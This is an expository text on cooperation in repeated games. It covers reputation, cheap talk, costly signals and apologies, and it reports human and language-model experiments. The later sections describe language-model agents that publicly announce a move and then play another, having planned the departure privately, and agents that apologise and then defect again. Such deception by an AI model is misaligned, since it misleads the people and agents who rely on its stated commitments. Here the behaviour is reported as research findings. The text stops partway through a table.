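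Under image scoring, the condition for indirect reciprocity is that the discount factor times the chance of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds c/b. At a discount factor of 0.9, agents must know reputations at least 37 per cent of the time. But this result assumes that agents always refuse recipients with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat good ones. The assumption removes the main difficulty with image scoring, which is that refusing a defector damages an agent's own reputation. Geng and colleagues also find that all of the leading eight norms are stable if the discount factor is above c/b and agents nearly always know reputations.

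Agents may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation is stable, as Kasberger and colleagues' experiments showed. Mutual defection is also stable, and Geng and colleagues' agents left it partly because of chance fluctuations in their experience. In a related game, agents escaped defection sooner when they learned from smaller samples, which fluctuate more.

### When experience and reputation conflict

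Few experiments have shown whether people rely on their own experience of someone or on the experiences of others when they know both. In *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*, Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001) adapted a game in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient can send some back. In their indirect version, people rewarded someone other than the person who had been kind to them. This is closer to upstream reciprocity than to reputation, and it did not make anyone choose between the two kinds of information. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* calls the results of such studies generally inconclusive.

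In *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013) let people use both their own experience with a partner and the partner's reputation. In the experiment, 180 Dutch students played in groups of 12 for at least 100 rounds. Each round, the computer randomly paired them as donor and recipient, and the donor could pay 150 points to give the recipient 250. Before deciding, donors could pay 5 points to see how often the recipient had recently helped them, and another 5 to see how often the recipient had helped others. Donors bought at least one kind of information before about half of their decisions.

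The table shows what donors did when they had bought both kinds and the two conflicted.

| What the donor saw | Helped | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient had usually helped the donor but not others | 41 | 18 |
| The recipient had usually helped others but not the donor | 24 | 29 |

Donors followed their own experience in 70 of these 112 decisions. Most helped someone who had treated them well but had a bad reputation, and nearly half helped someone who had treated them badly but had a good reputation. The difference between the rows is statistically significant, but the test treats every decision as independent, even though the same student could make several. It also covers only students who chose to pay for both kinds of information.

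Any two students could expect to meet about nine times in 100 rounds, and direct reciprocity does well in the 2021 simulations when meetings are frequent. The students also responded sensibly to the quality of information. When the experimenters falsified one in six of the reported decisions towards others, students shifted their requests towards their own experience. When they could see 20 decisions towards others but only two towards themselves, they requested reputations relatively more often, though many still paid to see the two decisions towards themselves.

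These students combined a partner's reputation with their own experience of that partner, although players in the original model gain nothing from mixing the two. When one was favourable, the other made less difference to whether they helped. This resembles the forgiving strategies in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, but the students were more willing to overlook a bad reputation than bad treatment of themselves. In that model, forgiving a neighbour's bad treatment is usually more valuable than overlooking a bad reputation.

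## When promises and threats can be believed

Ruth's neighbour might also promise to feed her cat whenever she goes away, or threaten never to help her again if she lets him down. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it binds no one, the listener can't check it at the time, and sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoffs. Cheap talk can therefore matter only by changing what people expect of one another.

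### Two tests for a message

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) start with an employer who has one job that suits able workers and another that suits less able ones. If each worker is happier in the job that suits her, the employer can ask workers how able they are, because nobody gains by lying. If everyone wants the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, everyone claims to be able and the employer learns nothing. In between, a worker who would like to exaggerate slightly may still answer a rough question honestly, because the only lie available is bigger than she wants.

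A listener can always ignore talk without making a mistake. If Ruth ignores whatever her neighbour says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, so she is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin accept that this is an equilibrium but find it absurd when two people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie.

They propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two colleagues want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to. Her message is self-committing because, if he believes her, he will go there and she will want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because, if she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to the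 wrong place.

A promise to cooperate in a single donation game isn't credible. If Ruth believes her neighbour and cooperates, he gets 2 points by keeping his word and 3 by breaking it. He also wants her to believe him whether or not he plans to keep his word, because her help is worth 3 points to him either way. Even if Ruth believed him, she would gain a point by defecting.

In the repeated game, the neighbour can promise to cooperate for as long as Ruth does. If she believes him and does the same, he can expect 20 points from keeping his word and 3 from breaking it at once. The promise is self-committing whenever δ is at least c/b, the condition for grim trigger.

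Talk is useful here because the repeated game has many equilibria, including permanent defection. Ruth and her neighbour could end up in any of them, depending on what each expects the other to do, and a proposal that both accept gives them the same expectation. Talk works less well if they want different arrangements. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they announce different plans, they are no closer to meeting, and arguing can use up much of what they would gain from agreeing.

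### Aumann's objection

The neighbour's promise in the repeated game still fails the second test. Even if he intends to defect at once, he wants Ruth to believe him, because he will then get 3 points instead of 0. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

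Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, so a promise to hunt stag is self-committing. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises her payoff from 7 to 8. She would therefore make the same promise as a hunter who plans to hunt stag, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information about what the players will do.

Farrell and Rabin recognised the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would help anyway. They note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and a limited reluctance to lie may be enough to make promises useful. Suppose half of all new neighbours intend to cooperate, and all of these promise to. If a share x of the others make the same promise, the chance that a promise is sincere is 1/(1 + x). At δ = 0.4, Ruth needs to be 75 per cent confident before she cooperates, so a promise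 persuades her if no more than a third of the would-be defectors lie. At δ = 0.9, she needs to be only about 6 per cent confident (1/18), so she would cooperate even if all of them lied.

Farrell and Rabin also note that such a promise would be self-signalling if cheating left the cheat worse off than if nobody had trusted him. Withholding help can't achieve this in the donation game, because a defector always gets at least 0. Costly punishment could, for example if Ruth were sure to take 4 points from the cheat in the next round. That loss would be worth 3.6 points today, more than the 3 he gains by deceiving her.

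Charness (2000) tested Aumann's claim in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 people in Barcelona. In some sessions, one player in each pair marked her intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and both then chose. Partners changed over ten rounds. In three versions of the stag hunt, 95 per cent of senders announced the move that was best for both, and both players made it in 86 per cent of games. Without messages, both made that move in only 13 to 21 per cent of games, depending on the version.

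In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where senders had a reason to break their word, 79 per cent announced that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of these did so, and receivers hardly ever cooperated either. The same kind of message was effective when the sender had no such reason, even though Aumann's objection applied. When Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message, behaviour in the stag hunt came closer to Aumann's prediction. Farrell had expected the order to matter, because a hunter who has already decided on rabbits can only use her message to mislead, whereas one who speaks first can still decide to do what the other now expects.

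*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* gives Aumann more support. Both players sent messages, and Charness reports that talk raised the share choosing the riskier, better move only from 19 to 42 per cent. After both had announced that move, players made it half the time. In a similar game where a player who chose the safe move had nothing to gain from misleading the other, they made it 96 per cent of the time. Greater risk does not explain the weaker effect of talk, because a player needed to be 7/8 confident in her partner both here and in Charness's riskiest version. The difference may arise because one-way messages work better than two-way ones, or because writing by hand makes people take their words more seriously.

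### A signal that a deceiver would not pay for

If words are not enough, the neighbour can do something that loses him points. Suppose he is either a lasting partner, who will cooperate for as long as Ruth does, or a deceiver, who will take her help once and give nothing back. Ruth can't tell which, so she decides to cooperate only if he first does some work for her that loses him K points.

A deceiver gains b from Ruth's help and pays K, so he stays away if K is greater than b. A lasting partner gains (b − c)/(1 − δ) and pays K, so he does the work if K is no greater than that. The signal therefore separates the two when

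b < K ≤ (b − c)/(1 − δ).

*Signaling Games* (2007) calls an equilibrium separating if different types of sender send different signals, and pooling if they all send the same one. For a signal to separate honest partners from deceivers in the running example, its cost must be above 3 points and can be as high as 20. Such a cost exists only if b is less than (b − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > c/b. If repetition is too short to sustain cooperation, it is also too short to make an honest partner willing to bear a higher signal cost than a deceiver would.

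This derivation assumes that Ruth sees the work, that both types lose the same number of points by doing it, and that both get nothing if she refuses to cooperate. It also assumes that the deceiver can use the signal on only one person. If he could show the same evidence to seven people and cheat each of them once, he would gain 21 points, more than a lasting partner gains from one relationship, and any amount of work that deterred him would also deter the lasting partner.

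A less obvious assumption is that the deceiver prefers 3 points now. A neighbour who expects to stay and cares about the future would earn 20 by cooperating, so he would have no reason to abuse Ruth's trust once he had gained it. Ruth can use the signal to judge whether her neighbour will stay and cares about later rounds, but not whether he is kind.

The next table compares the costs that work with the confidence Ruth would need to cooperate without any signal.

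| Continuation probability | Costs that separate the two types | Confidence needed without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Above 3, up to 3.33 | 75% |
| 0.5 | Above 3, up to 4 | 50% |
| 0.75 | Above 3, up to 8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | Above 3, up to 20 | 6% |

At δ = 0.4, Ruth needs a lot of reassurance, but the signal uses up at least nine tenths of what a lasting partner would gain. At δ = 0.9, it uses up a much smaller share, but Ruth would usually cooperate without it. If she thinks that one neighbour in ten is honest, she does better to cooperate with everyone and let the deceivers cheat her once than to refuse everyone, so nobody needs to send a signal. A costly signal is most valuable when people expect a long relationship but have almost no trust at the start.

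### Reputation as a bond

An honest partner has to give up something to send a costly signal, even though he never cheats. Reputation can support a promise with less sacrifice, because a person loses her reputation only by breaking her word.

Suppose Ruth meets a new partner in every round, still with δ = 0.9, and they promise each other to cooperate before they choose. Partners cooperate with her unless they have heard that she once broke a promise. If she has broken one, each later partner knows about it with probability q.

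By always keeping her promises, Ruth can expect 20 points. If she breaks one, she gets 3 now. After that she may as well break her word to everyone who hasn't heard, which brings her an average of 3(1 − q) in each of an expected nine later rounds. Keeping her promise is at least as good when

20 ≥ 3 + 27(1 − q),

or when q is at least 0.37. In general the condition is δqb ≥ c. A promise that is worthless between strangers thus becomes self-committing if enough people hear about broken ones.

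The deposit can also answer Aumann's objection. If Ruth intends to defect, she can avoid promising anything. Suppose she then gets nothing this round but keeps her good name, which is worth 18 points from the next round on. Promising and then defecting earns her more than that only if q is below 0.44. Above this level, a person who means to defect prefers to say nothing, so the promise is also self-signalling. When nine people in ten hear about a broken promise, a good name is worth about 15 points more to Ruth than a bad one, far more than she could gain from a single deception.

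Judging people by whether they keep their promises also avoids the main problem with image scoring, in which a donor damages her own reputation by refusing to help a defector. If Ruth has promised Carl nothing, she breaks no promise by refusing him. Observers need to know what she said and did, but they don't need to know anything about Carl. Unlike a contract, a reputation needs nobody to enforce it, but it gives no protection against a newcomer with no good name to lose or someone about to leave for good.

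### Why threats are harder to believe

Keeping a promise to cooperate is in the speaker's interest if the listener believes it. The speaker has to carry out a threat only if it has failed, and by then doing so may leave him worse off. If Ruth and her neighbour both play tit-for-tat, for instance, her promise to cooperate is credible, but her threat to copy any defection isn't, because retaliating after he defects leaves her about 9 points worse off than letting it go.

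Grim trigger avoids this difficulty, but players who can talk may renegotiate and agree to start again. Talking, which makes promises useful, can therefore also undermine threats. A reputation for carrying out threats would help Ruth only if it gained her at least the 9 points she loses by retaliating.

### People talking to an AI

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment that let people talk to a partner powered by a large language model. The 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.8. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected alone got 37 and the other got nothing. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.35.

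Most participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. One group could not talk to it, a second chatted with it before the first round of each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted before every round.

The closest comparison between human pairs comes from an experiment Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler published in 2024. Anwar and Georgalos copied its payoffs and continuation probability and calculated the rates in the last column from its data.

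| Opportunity to talk | Anwar and Georgalos, AI partner | Anwar and Georgalos, human partner | Dvorak and Fehrler, human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | Not tested | 26% |
| Before the first round | 84% | Not tested | 79% |
| Before every round | 85% | 76% | 90% |

A single exchange of messages before the game produced almost all of the gain with the AI. It raised cooperation in the first round from 58 to 92 per cent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89 per cent of games whether or not it could talk, so the change came from the people. The estimated share of people who always defected was 40 per cent without talk and close to zero with it. We would expect this if talk helps players settle on one of several equilibria, because cooperation was already an equilibrium without talk.

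The sessions without talk took place in Birmingham and those with talk to the AI took place in Lancaster, which weakens the comparison. However, the two universities have similar students, and a difference of 35 percentage points is probably too large for the location to explain.

In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, talking before every round raised cooperation by a further 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and that there was little to repair with GPT-5.2. When cooperation with it broke down, the human had usually defected first. The overall cooperation rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable. Dvorak and Fehrler's players also faced errors, so a player needed to be 40 per cent confident in her partner before cooperating, compared with 27 per cent in the newer experiment.

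A machine can get this effect with scripted messages, without conversing fluently. Jacob Crandall and colleagues reported in 2018 that such messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages raised cooperation to about the level of human pairs.

### Promises kept and threats dropped

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. Players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did kept that promise, when the condition was met, in 94 per cent of cases with one exchange and 98 per cent with chat before every round. Players who had threatened to punish a partner who then defected carried out the threat in only half of 108 cases. The researchers conclude that people keep promises but mostly bluff when they threaten.

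The data support a narrower conclusion, because these figures combine both speakers and GPT-5.2 did most of the talking. GPT-5.2 made conditional promises in 86 per cent of its opening messages, while people made them in fewer than 5 per cent of theirs. With chat before every round, people made only about 14 of roughly 558 threats. The finding that half of threats were not carried out is therefore mainly about GPT-5.2. Some of its threats may also have been warnings about how it would respond to the next defection, in which case cooperating until then would not have broken them.

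When both partners were human, people cooperated after 85 per cent of the messages in which they promised to. But they also cooperated after about 78 per cent of their other messages, so a listener could learn only a little about the speaker from a promise. The messages were usually about two words long, and none contained a threat or a condition. People still cooperated 76 per cent of the time, so they evidently didn't need to spell out a punishment. They may have taken the punishment for granted, since the researchers estimate that 40 per cent of them played tit-for-tat.

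When people played against the AI with the same opportunity to talk, none appeared to play tit-for-tat and 40 per cent appeared to cooperate unconditionally. This difference is uncertain because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI came after a defection.

### Announcements that models did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would make the moves they had announced in six one-round games. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

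The experimenters assigned the announcements, so this is not a rate of lying in the ordinary sense. They used every possible combination, including many that no sensible player would choose or keep. They also instructed each model to maximise its own outcome. The result shows that telling the models "you publicly announced" a move did little to make them play it, but it doesn't show what they would have promised if they had chosen their own announcements.

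The researchers then asked who would gain from each departure if everybody else kept to their announcements. Models departed from their announcements in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could gain without making the group worse off, and in 38.4 per cent of cases where they could gain at the group's expense. In one game, for example, five players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. If all five have announced that they will stay at home, one can go and gain 10 points without making the others worse off.

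Whether breaking a promise is harmless depends on whether the others keep theirs. In another of the games, at least one player has to volunteer or everyone loses 5 points. If two players have promised to volunteer, either can safely back out, but not both.

### Announcements that models wrote themselves

A follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models choose their own words. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose a move. The table shows how often the move differed from the announcement when all five agents used the same model.

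| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Going to a crowded bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering for the group | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Paying into a common pot | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint project | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The rates run from 0 to 98.6 per cent, though no single model covered the whole range. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the models had already written more than nine in ten of the departures into their private plans. A plan is also text that the model produced, so it may not show what led to the move.

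Agents broke their announcements least often, on average, in the joint project, as Farrell and Rabin's tests would suggest. Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that plans to do little gains nothing by persuading the others to work hard. All the Claude agents announced full effort, delivered it and earned the maximum. The other two models broke more than half of their announcements in the first round but only about one in ten by the last.

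The restaurant game is a prisoner's dilemma for five players. Each agent orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and they split the bill equally. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each agent gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often. The GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

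Llama's broken announcements did no harm because the agents acted more generously than they had said they would. There is little sign that the agents learned to read "expensive" as "cheap", since they rated one another's trustworthiness at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In principle, a group could learn to do this, because words can carry any meaning that speaker and listener share.

In the first round of the volunteering game, 98 per cent of the Llama agents said they would volunteer, but none did, and every group suffered the full loss. Any one agent could have backed out safely if the others had kept their word.

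Honesty also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and mostly stopped saying they wouldn't. In the game with a common pot, GPT-5.2 and Claude both became much more honest over the ten rounds. Judging by the payoffs, by the end the Claude agents were contributing about 2 of their 5 tokens on average, and the GPT agents almost nothing.

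When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the restaurant game, a single Llama agent often did badly. When it announced first, it averaged 0.82 points among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and ordering cheaply when the others said they would, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding.

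Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. The Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80 per cent of the time, while Llama's orders matched theirs only 55 per cent of the time. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents also scored higher, with 4.38 points to the GPT agents' 1.53. The experiment shows that mixing models can produce large and lasting differences in payoffs, but it is less clear that different readings of a promise cause them.

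## Apology and compensation after a defection

Ruth comes home to a hungry cat, and the neighbour who was supposed to feed it says he is sorry. He may have missed his train, or he may have decided not to bother. She can't tell which, and he gives up nothing by apologising in either case.

If she forgives every defection he apologises for, he can defect in every round, apologise each time and expect 30 points instead of 20. If she never forgives, a single missed train ends their cooperation. She can forgive at random, but this is safe only up to a probability of about 63 per cent. An apology could help her more if honest partners were more willing than exploiters to make one.

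### What an apology has to cost

Suppose an offender can restore cooperation by giving the victim γ points after each defection. A player earns b − c from a round of mutual cooperation, and b − γ if he defects and then compensates the victim. He has no reason to defect on purpose if γ is greater than c. The table shows the running example with a neighbour who defects and then compensates the victim in every round.

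| Payment γ | Neighbour's points per round | Ruth's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ruth loses 3 points each time her partner defects, but a payment of just over 1 point is enough to deter him, because defecting saves him only 1 point. This assumes that she notices every defection. If she noticed only half of them, the payment would have to exceed 2 points.

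The payment can also be too high. A neighbour who defected by mistake can expect 18 points from later cooperation, so he would rather end the relationship than pay more than that.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found the same lower limit in an evolving population. Its members played a repeated donation game in which helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 2, and each round was followed by another with probability 0.9. Before the game, players could agree to cooperate in every round, and whoever proposed the agreement paid a fee of 0.25. A defector could keep the agreement in force by apologising and paying γ. Otherwise the agreement ended and the defector had to pay 4.

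When players could not apologise, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement was broken. When an apology cost more than c, the most successful players cooperated, paid when they defected by mistake, and forgave partners who did the same. When apologies cost less, players who defected and apologised in every round took over, and there was less cooperation than when apologies were impossible. Honest players needed a slightly higher payment, about 1.19, to beat those who faked apologies and left others to propose the agreement, because the honest players also paid the fee for proposing it.

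When one move in ten was an error, apologising stopped being the best strategy once the compensation reached about 7. This is probably because a player who refused to apologise still received 7 whenever her partner defected by mistake, but lost only 4 for each of her own mistakes. In a version where players chose their own terms, those who demanded more compensation than they offered always did badly, and two such players would never forgive each other.

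A payment just above c deters someone who means to stay and keep paying, but not someone who wants one more favour and will then leave. Ohtsubo and Watanabe model the second kind of offender in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (2009). By the usual condition for a costly signal, the apology must cost more than the 3 points he would gain from one more favour and less than the 18 an honest partner can expect from the next round on.

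A fake apology may also fail to convince the victim, as sometimes happens in the model of guilt in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018). If Ruth believed one fake apology in three, a faker could expect to gain only 1 point from apologising, so he wouldn't make an apology that cost more than that. Rosenstock and O'Connor find that apologetic behaviour is most likely to evolve when relationships are long, apologies have a low or moderate cost, and guilt is hard to fake.

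### What the victim can infer

Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, treats the victim's decision as a problem of inference. A partner is either trustworthy or not, but luck also affects how he performs. After a bad result he decides whether to apologise. The victim then revises her opinion of him and compares him with whoever she could turn to instead. He apologises if

v(F₁ − F₀) > k,

where v is the value to him of keeping her, F₁ and F₀ are the chances that she stays with and without an apology, and k is what the apology costs him.

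Suppose trustworthy neighbours let Ruth down one time in ten and untrustworthy ones half the time, and she initially thinks the two kinds are equally common. The table shows how her estimate of a neighbour's trustworthiness changes under Bayes' rule.

| What Ruth has observed | Chance that he is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A failure | 17% |
| A failure, then an apology that both kinds always make | 17% |
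| A failure, then an apology that 90% of trustworthy and 10% of untrustworthy neighbours make | 64% |
| A failure, without that apology | 2% |

The injured partner learns nothing from an apology that requires no sacrifice, because everyone makes one. An apology that does require a sacrifice changes her opinion of the defector, but less so if she is already nearly certain about him. Ho's model therefore predicts that apologies work best early in a relationship.

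A purely verbal apology can still work if it exposes the speaker to a later loss. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, describe an arrangement in which the victim stays with a partner who apologises but leaves if he fails again, while she judges a partner who doesn't apologise on his results. A trustworthy partner accepts these terms because he seldom fails. Halperin and colleagues note that the threat to leave would not hold if the two could renegotiate, because once the apology has shown that he is trustworthy, she would rather forgive a second failure too.

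### Do people want apologies to cost something?

Ohtsubo and Watanabe told 42 Japanese students that another student, who was in fact invented, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen, given them the rest and then apologised. Everyone received the same short handwritten message, but half were told the sender had paid 500 yen to write it. Students rated the paid apology as more sincere, and one of the 21 who received it sent a complaint, compared with seven of the 21 who received the free apology. Compensation can't explain the difference because the fee supposedly went to the experimenter, not the students.

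In another test, students read about a friend who had taken their textbook without asking. They rated his sincerity at 4.67 out of 5 if he had waited an hour outside their workplace to apologise, 3.83 if he apologised without any trouble, and 3.41 if a train accident had stranded him for an hour. The students evidently responded to inconvenience that the offender chose to bear, and not just to his suffering.

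A victim can believe that an apology is sincere without forgiving the offender. Ohtsubo and Higuchi report that an apology's cost is more strongly associated with perceived sincerity than with forgiveness. Earlier experiments with repeated games, which Ohtsubo and Watanabe review, gave mixed results on free apologies. One found that they had little effect, while another found a small benefit, but a larger one from costly apologies. Ho's experiment found that free apologies helped and that an apology's cost made no significant difference.

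The strongest case for free apologies comes from a field experiment on eBay, reported in *The Power of Apology* (2009). Abeler, Calaki and colleagues worked with a large German seller that wanted 632 dissatisfied customers to withdraw a neutral or negative rating. The seller sent each customer one of three emails, chosen at random.

| Email | Customers who withdrew their rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
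| Offer of €2.50 | 19.3% |
| Offer of €5 | 22.9% |

The seller had an obvious motive to apologise and paid nothing for it, yet the apology worked twice as well as the money. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only costly apologies work. However, the emails offering money contained no apology or explanation, and they asked the customer to change the rating in return, which may have looked like a bribe. No group received only a request to change the rating, and none received both an apology and money. The experiment shows that an apology worked better than this particular offer, but not how much the apology achieved by itself or whether compensation would have strengthened it.

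Halperin and colleagues found almost the opposite among 1.5 million Uber customers whose trips had taken much longer than estimated. The company sent them an apology, a $5 coupon, both or neither. A coupon, with or without a basic apology, raised spending over the next week by about 1.5 per cent after subtracting the discount. An apology alone had no clear effect at first, and over 84 days it slightly reduced the number of trips. Customers opened only about 30 per cent of the emails, so the experiment was a weak test of how the apologies were worded.

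Halperin and colleagues point out that an eBay customer gives up almost nothing by withdrawing a rating. By contrast, a passenger who books again risks being late again. An apology alone may be enough to win a small concession but not to persuade someone to take another risk.

The Uber experiment also tested repeated apologies. After a third late trip, customers who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two. This fits the idea that people treat an apology as a promise to do better, and judge the company more harshly if it fails again.

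### Apologies between language models

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied what four language models did after apologising. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents what had supposedly happened in the last round. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move.

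Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the victim got 10. In a mild version, mutual defection gave each agent 8 points. In a harsh version, mutual defection also gave each agent 8, and mutual cooperation gave each 5.

The study produced 8,640 records, each covering two agents. In 480, the agents could apologise freely and knew only the last outcome. In another 7,680, they also knew what had happened in the round before and who had apologised in it. In the final 480, an apologising agent could offer compensation by taking on part of its partner's penalty.

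GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting, whether or not the partner had defected too, and rarely did so otherwise. Mistral Large 3 also apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent, and in the harsh version it sometimes apologised even after mutual cooperation. When agents knew about the earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised at least 95 percentage points more often after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. Claude apologised 14 points more often, and Mistral 11 points less often.

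Whether Claude apologised also depended on who had apologised in the previous round. After defecting alone, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both agents had apologised, but only 23 per cent of the time if only Claude had.

The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after a free apology.

| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after both defected | Its partner |
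|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Apologies predicted more cooperation from some models and less from others. After defecting while its partner cooperated, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it apologised and 41 per cent if it didn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it apologised and 94 per cent if it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for defections so regularly that their behaviour with and without an apology can't be usefully compared. Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising for exploiting its partner, but the partner, another copy of Gemini, cooperated less than half the time.

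Mistral's apologies after it was exploited were the least informative. In all 30 cases where the agents knew only the last outcome, both apologised and then defected.

The agents also chose a reason for each decision from a list, but their next move was still hard to predict from it. When agents had defected alone, knew about the earlier round, and said they were apologising to repair trust, both agents then cooperated about 74 per cent of the time for Claude and 23 per cent for Mistral.

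### What followed compensation

No model paid compensation unless it had defected. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which the apologising agent had defected alone.

| Model | Cases with compensation | Average payment | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
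| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results are the most suggestive evidence that compensation helps. Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. Its partner cooperated after all eight that came with compensation, but after only four of the 22 that didn't. Claude's results show the reverse, with both agents cooperating in three of its 14 cases with compensation and nine of the 16 without. Only Mistral also gave compensation after mutual defection. It did so in all 30 cases, giving an average of 2 points, and both agents then defected in 21 of them.

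These results are associations, because Ufeoshi and colleagues let the agents choose whether to apologise and how much to pay. The circumstances that led an agent to pay may also have affected what happened next. The penalties the agents shifted were only numbers in a prompt, and the experiment ended after one more move.

Some messages also suggest that the agents misunderstood the game. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. An agent that then defected was doing what it had proposed, even though it had called that choice cooperating.

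Because each model was paired only with itself, the results don't show how Claude, for example, would respond to an apology from Mistral. The agents also never played a real sequence of rounds, so the study can show whether an apology preceded one cooperative move, but not whether the offence was repeated later.

### How to judge an apology

Mistral compensated every partner it had exploited, then defected again in 12 of 30 cases, so a victim should not rely on the cost of compensation alone. Ruth can also treat the offender's next actions as evidence and weigh them in the same way as the apology.

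In the earlier calculation, a costly apology brought her estimate that her neighbour is trustworthy back up to 64 per cent. If he feeds the cat the next time, it rises to 76 per cent, and three more successes would take it above 90. If he fails the next time, it falls to 26 per cent. A second apology will not raise her estimate again if anyone who apologises once would apologise after every failure.

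She doesn't have to end the relationship at the second failure, since even a trustworthy neighbour fails one time in ten. But if the failures continue, the payments matter more for the points she receives than for what she can infer about him from them. If he paid 2 points for each defection, she would earn 1 point a round even if he never cooperated, which is better than nothing but half of what she would earn from mutual cooperation.

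## How AI agents retaliate, forgive and use reputations

### Early findings and newer models

Early experiments gave conflicting results on how language models respond to defection. Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that in ten-round games GPT-4 seldom cooperated again after a partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated from then on. Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Nicer than humans*, found some other early models more forgiving than people. But those models faced a different kind of partner, one that moved at random for 100 rounds, so retaliation could not influence it and forgiveness only lost points.

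Newer models differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in ten-round games, and the prompts stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated overall, just after a partner had cooperated, and just after a partner had defected.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
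|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
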